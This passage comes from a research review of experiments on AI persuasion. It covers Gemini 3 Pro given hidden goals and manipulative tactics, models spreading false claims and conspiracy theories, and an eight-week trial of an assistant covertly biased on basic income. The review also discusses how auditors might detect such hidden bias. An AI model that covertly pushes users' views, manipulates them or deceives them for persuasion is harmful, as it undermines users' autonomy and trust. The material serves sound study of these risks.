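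Two of the reviewers, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu of the University of Amsterdam, later wrote in a commentary quoted by Smithsonian Magazine that conversational AI has at least the potential to shape political attitudes "across diverse contexts". The three countries studied differ in their parties and electoral systems, but all are wealthy democracies.

### Policy, money and health in three countries

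Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three domains and three countries, including India.

| Participants | India | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1,024 | 1,362 | 1,217 |
| Finance | 900 | 1,203 | 1,206 |
| Health | 838 | 1,184 | 1,167 |
| All three domains | 2,762 | 3,749 | 3,590 |

In the policy task, participants discussed a national issue and could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and could then ask for professional advice and stake real bonus money on their choice. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements, and could then ask to speak to an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

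Participants were randomly assigned, about a third each, to one-sided information cards, a model with a hidden goal, or a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The table lists the groups in that order and gives the percentage of each with each outcome, with the three countries combined. "Switched" covers only people who began on the side opposite the promoted one. "Strengthened" covers those who began neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

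| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 31, 46, 49 | 35, 62, 65 | 46, 41, 55 |
| Strengthened their view | 47, 55, 56 | 17, 42, 49 | 58, 50, 59 |
| Signed a petition or sought advice | 34, 39, 40 | 17, 19, 20 | 20, 21, 21 |
| Gave up or staked money | 12, 15, 15 | 52, 60, 62 | 10, 10, 11 |

Akbulut and colleagues concluded that AI manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The largest odds ratio, 4.8, was for strengthened views in finance under the manipulative prompt, compared with 1.5 for policy and 1.0 for health. But the model strengthened fewer people's views in finance (49%) than in policy (56%) or health (59%). The finance odds ratio is so large because the finance cards strengthened only 17% of people's views. The team acknowledges that differences between the cards could explain part of the pattern. It presented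 the health cards as reviews by other users, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

Finance also has fewer people in the control group (1,020) than in either AI group (1,144 and 1,145). If the software gave everyone an equal chance of each condition, an imbalance this large would occur only about 1% of the time, so dropout may have been higher among people who read the cards. Dropout on that scale could not produce an odds ratio of 4.8, but it could affect the smaller differences in behaviour.

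### What the country comparison tested

Results differed across India, the US and the UK on every outcome in every domain. Indian participants strengthened their views less often in the policy and health tasks, but were more willing to sign, donate, seek advice or pay. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate. The British and American samples were otherwise fairly similar. According to the text, 9 of 14 comparisons between them were not significant, but the appendix lists 12 comparisons, of which 7 were not significant.

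These tests pooled the AI groups with the card readers, which hides how much the model added. If 60% of Indians and 30% of Britons signed a petition after reading the cards, and 66% and 36% signed after talking to the model, the overall signing rates would differ greatly between the countries even though the model added 6 percentage points in both. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation results from one country may not generalise to another, which may be true but does not follow from these tests.

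The right analysis would estimate the model's advantage over the cards in each country and compare the estimates. The team says it aims to release its data, which would let others do this. But the comparison would be imprecise. For switching sides on policy, each country has only about 180 people per group, so the analysis would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two countries only if one's odds ratio were about 2.4 times the other's.

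The materials also varied by country. Indian participants discussed Indian policies, such as replacing farm subsidies with cash payments, and chose between Indian funds with different expected returns. In a good year, the stable fund gained around 12% in India and 8% in the other two countries. Local versions make the task more realistic and relevant to participants, but differences in results between countries may be due to the different funds or policies.

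### Manipulative tactics and success

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether a model that manipulates more often persuades more people. They had another language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 8.8% of replies when the persuading model had only a hidden goal, and in 30.3% when the persuading model was instructed to manipulate.

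More than tripling the rate made little visible difference. The share of people who switched sides was 46% with the hidden goal alone and 49% with manipulative instructions, and the interval for the difference is about −3 to 9 percentage points. Within conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging an outside group and casting doubt on sources of information were associated with more. None of the tactics predicted behaviour. These correlations are hard to interpret, because a model may appeal to fear or guilt in response to someone who is already resisting.

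The automated judge adds some uncertainty because it was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Such mistakes tend to hide real relationships between tactics and outcomes.

The result also comes only from policy conversations. In health conversations, 55% of people switched sides when the model had manipulative instructions and 41% when it didn't, a significant difference. The team did not count tactics in those conversations, so nobody knows whether the tactics caused the difference. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore an unreliable substitute for measuring persuasion, but these results don't show that manipulation never works.

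Simulated participants cannot replace real ones either. When a language model played the participant, the rates of manipulative replies were 22.3% and 64.5%, more than twice the rates with people.

### Other languages and poorer countries

As of 5 December 2026, no group of laboratories seems to have run a coordinated replication of an AI persuasion effect. Lin and colleagues came from universities in three countries, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, but they worked as one team and revised the design between trials. Akbulut and colleagues all worked for the company whose model they tested.

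Evidence from outside rich, English-speaking countries is also scarce. Apart from the Polish trial, published experiments on persuasive conversations in languages other than English seem to be rare, and the Indian materials in Akbulut and colleagues' appendix are in English. India is a lower-middle-income country, but the Indian participants came from crowd-working platforms, which leave out people without regular internet access. There seems to be no comparable trial from a low-income country.

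Language needs to be tested separately from country, because a model may argue less well in a language that was rare in its training data. If a chat had a smaller effect in Swahili in Tanzania than in English in Britain, the cause could be the model's weaker Swahili or a difference between the audiences. Researchers could separate the two by recruiting bilingual people in one country and randomly assigning the language of the conversation.

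The conspiracy dialogues would suit a multi-site replication better than election trials. Participants name their own theory, so the protocol doesn't need a candidate or policy that people recognise everywhere. The code is also public. Adjusting for participants' initial ratings would help less than it does with candidates, because everyone in the analysis starts as a believer. Even without adjustment, ten sites would need about 8,600 people, fewer than the 10,101 whom Akbulut and colleagues recruited.

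## When the model changes: versions, prompts, refusals and retired systems

A team that wants to repeat a 2025 trial can recruit new participants and reuse the questionnaire, but it may not be able to get the same model. Most trials use closed models, which run only on their developer's computers, so nobody outside the company can keep a copy. The developer can update or withdraw them at any time. GPT-4.5 was one of the most persuasive models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers in July 2025, months before *Science* published the results.

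A model can change during a trial. While Costello and colleagues were collecting data for *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Google upgraded its Gemini 3 Pro service to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results for Gemini 3 Pro come from two models.

Replies also vary when the model stays the same. Participants type different things, and even the same message can get a different answer each time, because a language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but a repeat study can aim only for a similar mix of replies.

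### Size, training and prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 to find out what makes a model persuasive. They measured a model's size by the amount of computation used in its initial training. The smallest, a Qwen model from Alibaba, moved opinion by 1.2 points. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 5,000 times as much computation, moved it by 8.7 points. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1).

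That average combines two kinds of model with different results. Among open models that the team had given the same conversational training, a tenfold increase added 1.8 points. Among models whose developers had finished training them in their own ways, it added 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The paper's prediction of a 1.6-point gain for a model ten times larger than the best of early 2025 therefore relies heavily on the open models.

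The team also tried two kinds of post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. In the first, fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had persuaded people. In the second, the team trained another model to predict how much a reply would change a participant's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change the participant's mind most.

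| Change | Effect without it, in points | Effect with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply selection, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 9.0 | 51% |
| Reply selection, Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 9.8 | 28% |
| Reply selection, commercial models | 9.8 | 10.4 | 6% |
| Fine-tuning, both Llama models | 7.3 | 7.6 | 4%, not significant |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 10.6 | 27% |

According to the paper's abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". That figure comes from the smaller Llama model. The gain for commercial models was far smaller, perhaps because their replies vary less, which gives reply selection less to choose from. The small model's result still matters for risk because the model can run on a laptop and, with reply selection, was about as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o.

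Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that fine-tuning on persuasive arguments made a small Llama model more persuasive. They had 835 Americans on Prolific read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny. Three groups read texts from successive versions of the model. The team trained the first version on conspiracy websites, then trained the second to imitate persuasive arguments as well. The third had further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, a method called preference optimisation. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 SD (roughly 0.1 to 0.5), where the SD is that of changes in attitude, not of attitudes themselves. Preference optimisation added 0.03 SD, but the interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.2, so the study could have failed to detect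 a useful gain.

The two results on fine-tuning are probably compatible, because the models had different starting points. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models that could already hold an ordinary conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their persuasive version with one last trained on conspiracy websites. That earlier version may have argued poorly about pennies, so fine-tuning for persuasion may simply have taught the model to write a normal argument again. Their study had no group that read texts from an ordinary Llama model, and they did not preregister it.

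The fifth group in the study by Dalmiere and colleagues read texts by GPT-4, which changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. This is surprising because Hackenburg and Margetts had found that short GPT-4 messages moved opinion by about 5 or 6 points. Dalmiere and colleagues identify the model in their main text only as "GPT-4", a name that covered several releases, so a second team would not know which one to test.

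### More persuasive and less accurate

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect about 0.3 points larger. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

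The false claims may be a by-product of saying more, rather than the reason people change their minds. When the team told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, the model was no more persuasive. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims make a model more persuasive.

The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release in a direct comparison, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The gain in persuasion is slightly larger than the 3.2 points the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in training computation. The team attributes the gain to post-training, which is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the size of either release, so a difference in size cannot be ruled out.

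Changes in measurement can look like changes in a model. The accuracy of GPT-4.5 with the fact-based prompt rose from 56% in the second study to 72% in the third, only weeks later, while its persuasion effect hardly changed. Either the model or some other part of the procedure had changed, possibly the fact-checker, which was a version of GPT-4o. Comparisons of accuracy within one study, such as that of the two GPT-4o releases, are safer.

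### A conclusion that aged quickly

Chen, Kalla and colleagues reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (May 2025) that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertising. Their first experiment compared a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The chat moved attitudes by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

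The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The two were equally effective at changing the share of people who supported a policy, but the advertisements did slightly better on the full scale (p = 0.018). The team estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that campaigns would struggle to get enough people to chat. It concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, but warned that this could change as models improved.

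Three months later, some of the same researchers began collecting data that changed the first part of that conclusion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in two studies. On college fees, chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 43-second advertisement. These figures are changes in the share of people, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues report points on a scale.

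On the minimum wage, chatbots changed the share by 13.6 percentage points and an advertisement by an estimated 5.9. The team got the second figure by reweighting the 2025 estimate of 9.7 to match the new participants, because a technical fault had replaced the advertisement with a blank page. Without the reweighting, the chatbots would still be ahead by 3.9 points (z = 2.2). The later of the two studies, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, did not include an advertisement. The claim that recent models beat campaign advertisements therefore relies on a single randomised comparison, with one advertisement on one issue.

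The team attributes the change since 2025 to more capable models, but its prompts had also changed. In 2025 it told Claude to build rapport, show vulnerability and listen actively, a style that campaigners call deep canvassing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models given a deep canvassing prompt were 1.5 points less persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 644 words in a typical chat compared with 281 in the same number of turns. Neither 2026 study included any of the older Claude models, so no one can tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the prompt.

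### One prompt, opposite effects

In their 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues also tested whether a result about prompts replicates. They took the instruction to rely on facts and evidence directly from Hackenburg and colleagues and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade. The table gives the percentage of people persuaded under each instruction, minus the change in the placebo group, with the issues combined.

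| Model | Plain prompt | Fact-based prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 3.3 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be due to chance, but the losses for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are not. On the full five-point scale, the August results agree better with the original finding. The fact-based prompt added about 0.09 points for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini, which would be 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, close to the gain of 2.3 that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The prompt lowered GPT-4.1's effect by about as much as it raised Claude's.

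The benefit of the fact-based prompt replicated for some models and reversed for others, and a model's developer does not predict which. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4.5 and the March release of GPT-4o gained more from the prompt than the older GPT-4o did. A team that tested only OpenAI's models would have recommended the prompt in spring 2025 and advised against it by November.

The ranking of models also depends on the prompt. With both prompts combined, Claude was the most persuasive in each study, and Grok was usually the least. In November, Claude persuaded 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 14.7% and Grok 11.8%. But GPT-5 was ahead of Claude with the plain prompt, and when each model gets its most persuasive prompt, Claude and GPT-5 tie at just over 20%. Someone assessing the risk of misuse should compare models using each one's most persuasive prompt, because a campaign would try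 several and keep the one that worked.

To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 4,790 chatbot conversations from November on ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change, in contrast to the earlier finding about factual claims. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 used them most with the plain prompt. This association may partly result from persuasion, since a model is more likely to suggest phoning a politician once the person has started to agree. The team could not do the same analysis for GPT-4.1 because a technical fault prevented them from recording its conversations.

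### When a model refuses or argues the other side

Trials normally report the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, which assumes that the model delivered the treatment. Costello and colleagues found a case where the model mostly didn't. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100, and randomly assigned each to a model told to argue for or against the theory. An automated judge then used the model's first substantive reply to classify whether the model had followed the instruction. The table covers people whose model was told to promote the theory.

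| Model | Followed the instruction | Claims rated false | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 27% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 85% | 6% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 declined outright in only 15.6% of conversations. In 62.5% it argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief fell. This result does not show a failure to persuade, because most of these participants had a debunking conversation.

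A trial can also miss an effect when a model doesn't follow its instructions consistently. Suppose the model follows them in 40% of chats and raises belief by 15 points, argues the other way in 30% and lowers it by 20, and refuses in the remaining 30%, with no effect. The average change is 0.4 × 15 − 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 0. The trial would report no effect, although 70% of participants had the kind of conversation that shifts belief.

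Dropping only the chats in which the model disobeyed could leave different theories in the two groups, because a model may refuse to promote some theories and not others. For the GPT-4o studies, Costello and colleagues also checked whether the model would have followed the opposite instruction in each conversation, and compared only conversations in which it followed the instruction it was given and would have followed the other. When GPT-4o had to use true claims, promoting a theory was still 3.1 points less effective than debunking it (0.1 to 6.1). Requiring true claims therefore weakened the model's arguments as well as making it disobey more often.

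Whether a model refuses also depends on the release and the prompt. With OpenAI's standard safeguards, GPT-4o promoted theories as readily as a version without them, while the later GPT-5.2 usually refused. A different prompt might have made GPT-5.2 comply. Papers should therefore report both the average effect, which is relevant to someone who uses the model as it comes, and how often the model followed its instructions.

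Two other findings make the successful promotion of conspiracy theories less alarming. After the main chat, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and in the first two studies belief then fell below its starting level. In the study of the four newer models, promotion had little effect on whether people said they would post in favour of the theory. The share who said they would rose by about 9 percentage points after talking to Claude or Grok, not quite a statistically significant change, and fell by 24 points after debunking conversations.

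Claude Opus 4.6's effect in the table is about twice GPT-4o's, but we don't know how much of that difference comes from the model and how much from the audience, because no one in the last study had a persuasive chat with GPT-4o. The newer models talked to people who were on average more than ten years younger than those in the first two studies. These models also wrote about twice as many words as standard GPT-4o.

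### What a study has to keep

These trials show which records a second team would need.

| Record | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Model identifier and date for every reply | Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro during a trial |
| Full system prompt | A different prompt nearly halved the effect of GPT-5 |
| Temperature, tools, length limits and reply selection | Choosing among 12 replies raised one model's effect by 51% |
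| All transcripts, including refusals | No one can examine why the fact-based prompt hurt GPT-4.1 |
| Version and prompt of any model used as a judge | The accuracy of GPT-4.5 jumped between two studies |

Some of this is already common practice. Chen and colleagues named the exact Claude releases in 2025 and printed their prompts, and Costello and colleagues put their conversations online. Hackenburg and colleagues published their code and aggregated data but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. That is reasonable for political discussions, though a restricted archive would let other researchers check the conversations without making them public.

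Small inconsistencies show why model identifiers should come from automatic logs. *Levers* lists the smaller Llama model in its first study as Llama 3 but refers to it in the results as Llama 3.1, which is a different release. Chen and colleagues date their test of Gemini 3 to early November 2025, but Google released that model on 18 November. The date may be approximate, or the team may have had early access.

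Transcripts cannot replace a retired model in a replication, because new participants could read the conversations but not take part in them. In the 2025 experiments, talking to a model was about 3 points more persuasive than reading a message it had written.

### An old model as a fixed reference

A practical remedy is to include the same old model in every new trial. It should be an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because its developer cannot change or withdraw the copies that researchers already hold. If an old model appears in both an earlier and a later trial, the difference between the new model's result and the old one's splits into two parts:

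new (later) − old (earlier) = [new (later) − old (later)] + [old (later) − old (earlier)]

The first bracket compares two models on the same people at the same time, so it measures the effect of changing the model. The second compares results for one model across two trials, so it reflects differences in the participants and anything else that changed between trials.

Hackenburg and colleagues used several models more than once, although they did not set out to test this method. The table gives each model's effect in points, with its standard error in brackets.

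| Model | December to January | March to April | April to May |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 release | 8.4 (0.3) | 8.5 (0.6) | 8.6 (0.4) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.7 (0.3) | 8.1 (0.3) | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 (0.5) | 5.9 (0.4) | – |
| GPT-4.5 | – | 11.4 (0.7) | 10.5 (0.4) |

None of these models changed by more than chance would explain. Comparing GPT-4o in the first and third studies would show its effect rising from 8.4 to 11.8 points, but the second figure came from the March release. With the August release as the reference, 3.2 points of that 3.4-point rise came from the new release and 0.2 from everything else. The interval for the 0.2 runs from about −0.8 to 1.1, so nearly all of the rise came from the new release.

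This was an easy test, because the three studies took place within six months on the same platform, and many people took part more than once. A reference model would be more useful where the audiences differ more, as they do between the Prolific participants and the registered voters studied by Velez and colleagues. The second bracket would then measure the effect of recruitment, if both trials used the same topic and procedure. Chen and colleagues included Grok 4 in both of their 2026 studies, but it cannot serve as a reference model because it argued one side to everyone in August and argued against each person's existing view in November.

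The calculation also assumes that a change in the audience affects both models equally. People who are used to better chatbots might find an old one clumsy and stop listening, but still respond to the new one. The comparison would then overstate how much the model improved. A second reference model of a different age would help reveal this. A fixed advertisement is also a useful check because it needs no server, but it would miss a change in how people feel about AI.

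Using a reference model mainly requires more participants. If first ratings explain 80% of the variance in final ratings, each of the two trials needs about 1,000 people in the reference group and 1,000 in the control group to detect a 2-point change in the reference model's effect with 80% power. Large trials already have a control group of that size. Llama 3.1 405B could serve as the reference model and is nearly as persuasive as some commercial models, but it needs expensive hardware. The 8B version is easy to run but has a smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained both models further for conversation, so a team comparing its results with theirs would need those adjusted weights, not only Meta's originals.

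## From a paid conversation to ordinary use and real actions

For nearly every conversation described so far, researchers chose the topic or the kind of belief, paid people to discuss it, and usually measured opinions as soon as the chat ended. In ordinary use, someone may talk to a chatbot every day without mentioning politics, and a voter can delete a campaign's text message unread. AI's influence on public opinion therefore depends on how often persuasive conversations happen as well as how well they work. Its influence on elections and causes also depends on what people do afterwards.

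### Receiving and accepting a message

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps. A person first has to receive a message, by coming across it and taking it in, and then has to accept it. John Zaller built a theory of public opinion around these steps in 1992, and Velez and colleagues use them to explain why a chatbot might persuade people in a survey but not outside one. Across a population,

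average effect = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

In a survey experiment, nearly everyone in the treatment group has the conversation, so the result estimates only the effect on people who have one. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only 2% of voters have one, the electorate moves by 0.2 points.

Multiplying a survey's result by the share of people reached can still give too large a number, because the people reached may be unusually hard to persuade. Suppose half of an electorate follows politics closely. In that half, 60% of people have a persuasive conversation, and it moves them by 2 points. In the other half, only 10% have one, but it moves them by 10 points. The electorate as a whole moves by

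0.5 × 0.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.1 points

A survey experiment on the same electorate would find an average effect of 6 points. Multiplying that by the 35% who have a conversation outside the survey gives 2.1 points, almost twice the true figure. Velez and colleagues expect something similar with real chatbots, because the people who bring up politics are probably the most engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

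The psychologist Carl Hovland described a similar gap in 1959. Experiments often changed the opinions of a large part of the audience, while surveys during real campaigns found that few people had changed their minds. Hovland argued that both results could be right. An experimenter has a captive audience, whereas a campaign mostly reaches people who already agree with it. Experimenters also tended to pick topics on which opinions were easy to change, and to measure opinions soon after the message. Most AI persuasion trials share at least two of these three features of the experiments.

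### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

A company that runs a popular chatbot could quietly tell it to favour one side. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues tested the effect of a subtler version of this. They built an assistant with web search, a voice mode and a choice between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

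The voters used the assistant for four weeks so that they would get to know it. In August 2026 the team randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

| Group | People | Assistant during the next eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view of basic income | Neutral, about autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Overtly persuasive, about basic income |
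| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Neutral, about autumn |

Under the hidden instruction, the assistant was to bring up universal basic income only when a conversation already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It was to mention the idea in passing, with one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. The team chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it.

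The team expected almost everyone in the hidden persuasion group to encounter at least one mention of the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. The team then added to everyone's home page an economic news story and a set of suggested questions about money, and by the end 60% had encountered the topic at least once. Reaching that share without the additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

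The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. With about 65 conversations per person, mentions spread at random would have reached roughly 89% of the group. They reached fewer people because some users rarely discussed anything that led to the subject.

| Outcome | Hidden persuasion (95% interval) | One overt conversation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-question index, SD | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
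| The same, on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Basic income of $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The last row treats the question about $1,500 a month as a vote, with neutral answers counted as votes against. On the index, the effect of hidden persuasion just reached significance on the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025). A two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.05. Seven weekly surveys during the trial, each with one question on basic income, showed no detectable effect and no sign of growth over time. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that any effect was small than that an effect existed. Even the top of the interval is about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

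### Why rare exposure explains only part of the gap

Perhaps hidden arguments work as well as open ones and simply reached too few people. To check this, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the difference that assignment made to exposure. Among people who took the final survey, being in the hidden persuasion group raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. This gives

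effect on the exposed = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

with an interval from 0 to about 0.14. The calculation assumes that the instruction affected attitudes only through those conversations.

Missed exposure explains only part of the smaller effect. If the 51% of people who saw the arguments had moved by 0.36 SD, as they did after the overt chat, the group's average would have been 0.36 × 0.51 = 0.18 SD. The actual average was about a fifth of that, because people who saw the arguments responded more weakly than they did after the overt chat.

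The response was probably weaker partly because the assistant wrote so little about the policy. In a typical conversation where it raised basic income, it wrote 54 words in sentences naming the policy, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People also pay less attention to a passing remark in a conversation about a household budget than to an argument that is the conversation's main subject.

Timing may also explain some of the gap, because people rated the policy immediately after the overt chat, but some had seen the hidden arguments weeks before the final survey. Among those who had discussed a suitable subject within 24 hours of that survey, the average effect was 0.099 SD, and the estimated effect on those exposed to the arguments was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the overt effect. With a seven-day window, the estimate for the exposed fell to 0.087 SD. These comparisons were not in the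 registered plan, and they select people by what they did during the trial, but they suggest that measuring sooner would have narrowed the gap. Politeness may also have inflated the overt effect.

Weak models are a less likely explanation, since both had moved crowdworkers by more than 0.5 SD in the team's Prolific pilot. Secrecy alone isn't enough to explain the result either. In July, before the main trial, the team gave half of its users an assistant with a hidden instruction to defend social media's effect on mental health, gave the other half an assistant that presented both sides, and paid everyone to discuss the subject. The biased assistant moved attitudes by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one, which is less than half the effect of the overt chat on basic income but five times the effect of the hidden arguments when users chose their own subjects.

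Velez and colleagues also report that more exposure did not bring more persuasion. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many opportunities the assistant would have to persuade them. The third with the highest predictions averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the lowest third averaged 0.78, yet the effect was no larger among people with higher predictions. This is weak evidence. If each persuasive conversation moved attitudes by about 0.03 SD, which fits the overall result, the effect should rise by roughly 0.014 SD for each standard deviation of predicted exposure. The trial would probably have missed an increase that small, because its estimate had a standard error of 0.021.

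### Departures from the plan

The team registered its analyses on 6 August 2026, before collecting any outcome data, and lists six departures from that plan. The most visible is that it added the news story and suggested questions partway through. Every group got them, so they do not bias the comparison. They also raised exposure, which makes the small effect harder to attribute to a lack of effort.

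Two departures from the plan involved choices the team could have made differently. The plan didn't say how to turn the five-point question into support or opposition, so the figures of 1 and 21 percentage points depend on a rule made later. The team also simplified its method of predicting openings, and it checked that method eleven hours after the final survey opened, when it had already seen preliminary results. The check used only conversation logs, which limits how much those results could have biased it.

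Two other changes to the plan matter little. In the weekly surveys, the team compared the hidden persuasion group with the other two groups combined, rather than with the control group alone, but it also reports the registered comparison. It also applied a stricter correction than planned to people's ratings of the assistant.

The sixth change lost the most information. The team cancelled a second final survey, due four weeks after the first, because the effect of hidden persuasion was so small. But the overt conversation had a large effect, and the survey would have measured how much of that effect lasted among registered voters.

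### Could a company do better?

The trial made hidden persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, the home page steered them towards economics, and basic income is unusually easy to bring up. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. An assistant with a hidden position on abortion would have had far fewer chances to promote it, and most users would have had firmer views on the subject.

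Other features of the trial reduced the effect. The team changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train the model to persuade, make it repeat an argument more often, or choose biased sources for its web searches. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the trial began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material.

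A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. Even with the mild instruction, participants rated the assistant 0.13 SD higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them, and they were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. They did not send noticeably fewer messages during the trial, but they were being paid to stay, and some might have left a commercial service.

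Velez and colleagues add that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by sending the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. This would work best against a change applied to all users. But the assistant in the trial argued different sides to different people, and an auditor whose accounts gave no hint of the user's views might have seen less of the persuasion.

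### Signing and giving

The eight-week trial measured opinions, but campaigns usually also want actions, such as votes or donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments on Prolific with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. In conversations lasting about seven minutes, models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 tried to persuade people to sign one of several real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, farm animals and child poverty.

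After the chat, participants could sign the petition by opening a separate website, entering their name and email address, and agreeing to receive messages from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The comparison group had chatted about something neutral, such as recycling.

| Outcome | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
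| Chose the petition's organisation over another charity | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | – |
| Clicks on a tedious task to raise money (maximum 100) | +2.3 | – |

The main result held up when the team repeated the experiment with newer models, other strategies and two new petitions. The new strategies cannot explain the whole rise from 12.8 to 19.7, because one prompt, which told the model to give facts about the issue, appeared in both experiments, and its effect also rose, from about 12 to 16.2. The effect on the clicking task is less secure, because it was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

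### Opinions and actions responded to different prompts

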